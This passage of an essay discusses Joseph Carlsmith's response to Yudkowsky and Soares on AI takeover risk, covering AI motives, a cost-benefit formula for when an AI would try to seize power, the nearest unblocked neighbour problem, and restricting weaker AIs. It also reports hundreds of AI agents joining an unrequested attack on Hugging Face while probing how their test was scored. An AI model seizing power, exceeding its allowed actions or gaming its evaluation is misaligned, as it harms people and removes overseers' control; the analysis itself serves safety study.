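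The comparison with animals supports both sides. Many people would pay a little to spare a chicken pain, but people still factory-farm chickens because they like the taste. Slight kindness protects the weak only when it conflicts with nothing the strong want more. Slight kindness in an AI could be enough to prevent human extinction, but people would depend on how the AI understood their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares would still regard a small reserve for humans as a tragedy, because people would have lost the rest of the universe.

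### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

In his answer to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith prefers AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, even if the future they would most like is a bad one. He accepts that a superintelligence optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would produce a world nearly worthless to us, and he thinks it plausible that present training methods give AIs strange motives. He wrote this shortly before he joined Anthropic, speaking only for himself.

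Even an AI with exactly the right long-term values could take control from humans if it concluded that they were likely to spoil the best possible future. Carlsmith therefore looks to motives that apply to the action itself, such as a refusal to lie. Someone who refuses to lie won't tell one lie now to avoid five later, whereas someone trying to minimise lying would.

The book argues that among an AI's many strange desires at least one will be impossible to satisfy, so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting something isn't enough to make an agent act on it. Suppose that success in taking over is worth 100 to an AI, failure costs it 50, and its aversion to the methods it would have to use counts for 30. If *q* is its chance of success, it will try only if

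100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) − 30 > 0,

which means that *q* must be above about 0.53. With an aversion of 120, it wouldn't try even if success were certain. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares often picture an AI so powerful that *q* is close to 1 and nearly every method is available. For less powerful AIs, people can lower *q* by limiting what the systems are able to do.

He also argues that motives about actions needn't match human concepts exactly. An image classifier can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even though it makes some mistakes no person would. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty in training but differs in a few odd cases. This AI may still refuse to lie its way to power, if its opportunities to do so aren't among those cases. Two honest people would also disagree about some bizarre examples, but we don't usually infer that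 one of them can't be trusted. Carlsmith says he has seen no good argument that small errors in this kind of motive would usually lead to catastrophe.

The comparison with cats works best if the AI isn't searching for exceptions. Suppose its standard wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An AI that considers a single harmful plan will almost certainly reject it. But if it has a strong reason to find a plan that passes, and examines 10,000 harmful ones, it can expect to find about ten. Carlsmith recognises this danger, which AI researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem because an agent blocked from one route to a goal takes the closest one still open. Making the aversion stronger doesn't help with routes it doesn't cover, and an aversion that is too strong could make the AI useless.

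As evidence, Carlsmith cites how well present AIs behave in cases they weren't trained on. He complains that pessimists learn from every strange failure but not from the many times nothing goes wrong. The failures he had seen also seemed to come from fairly familiar aims, such as finishing a task, and he knew of no clear case of an AI rebelling for an alien vision of the future. The later attack on Hugging Face partly fits this pattern, because the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. But it counts against relying on AIs to follow instructions as well as they do now, since hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for.

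Carlsmith also thinks people should try very hard to avoid relying on such motives in a full superintelligence. He says it is "an extremely scary situation" if strange motives are the normal result of present methods. His plan is to restrict what somewhat weaker AIs can do, use their work to study motives, and move to better methods of building AIs before anyone builds a system too powerful to restrain.
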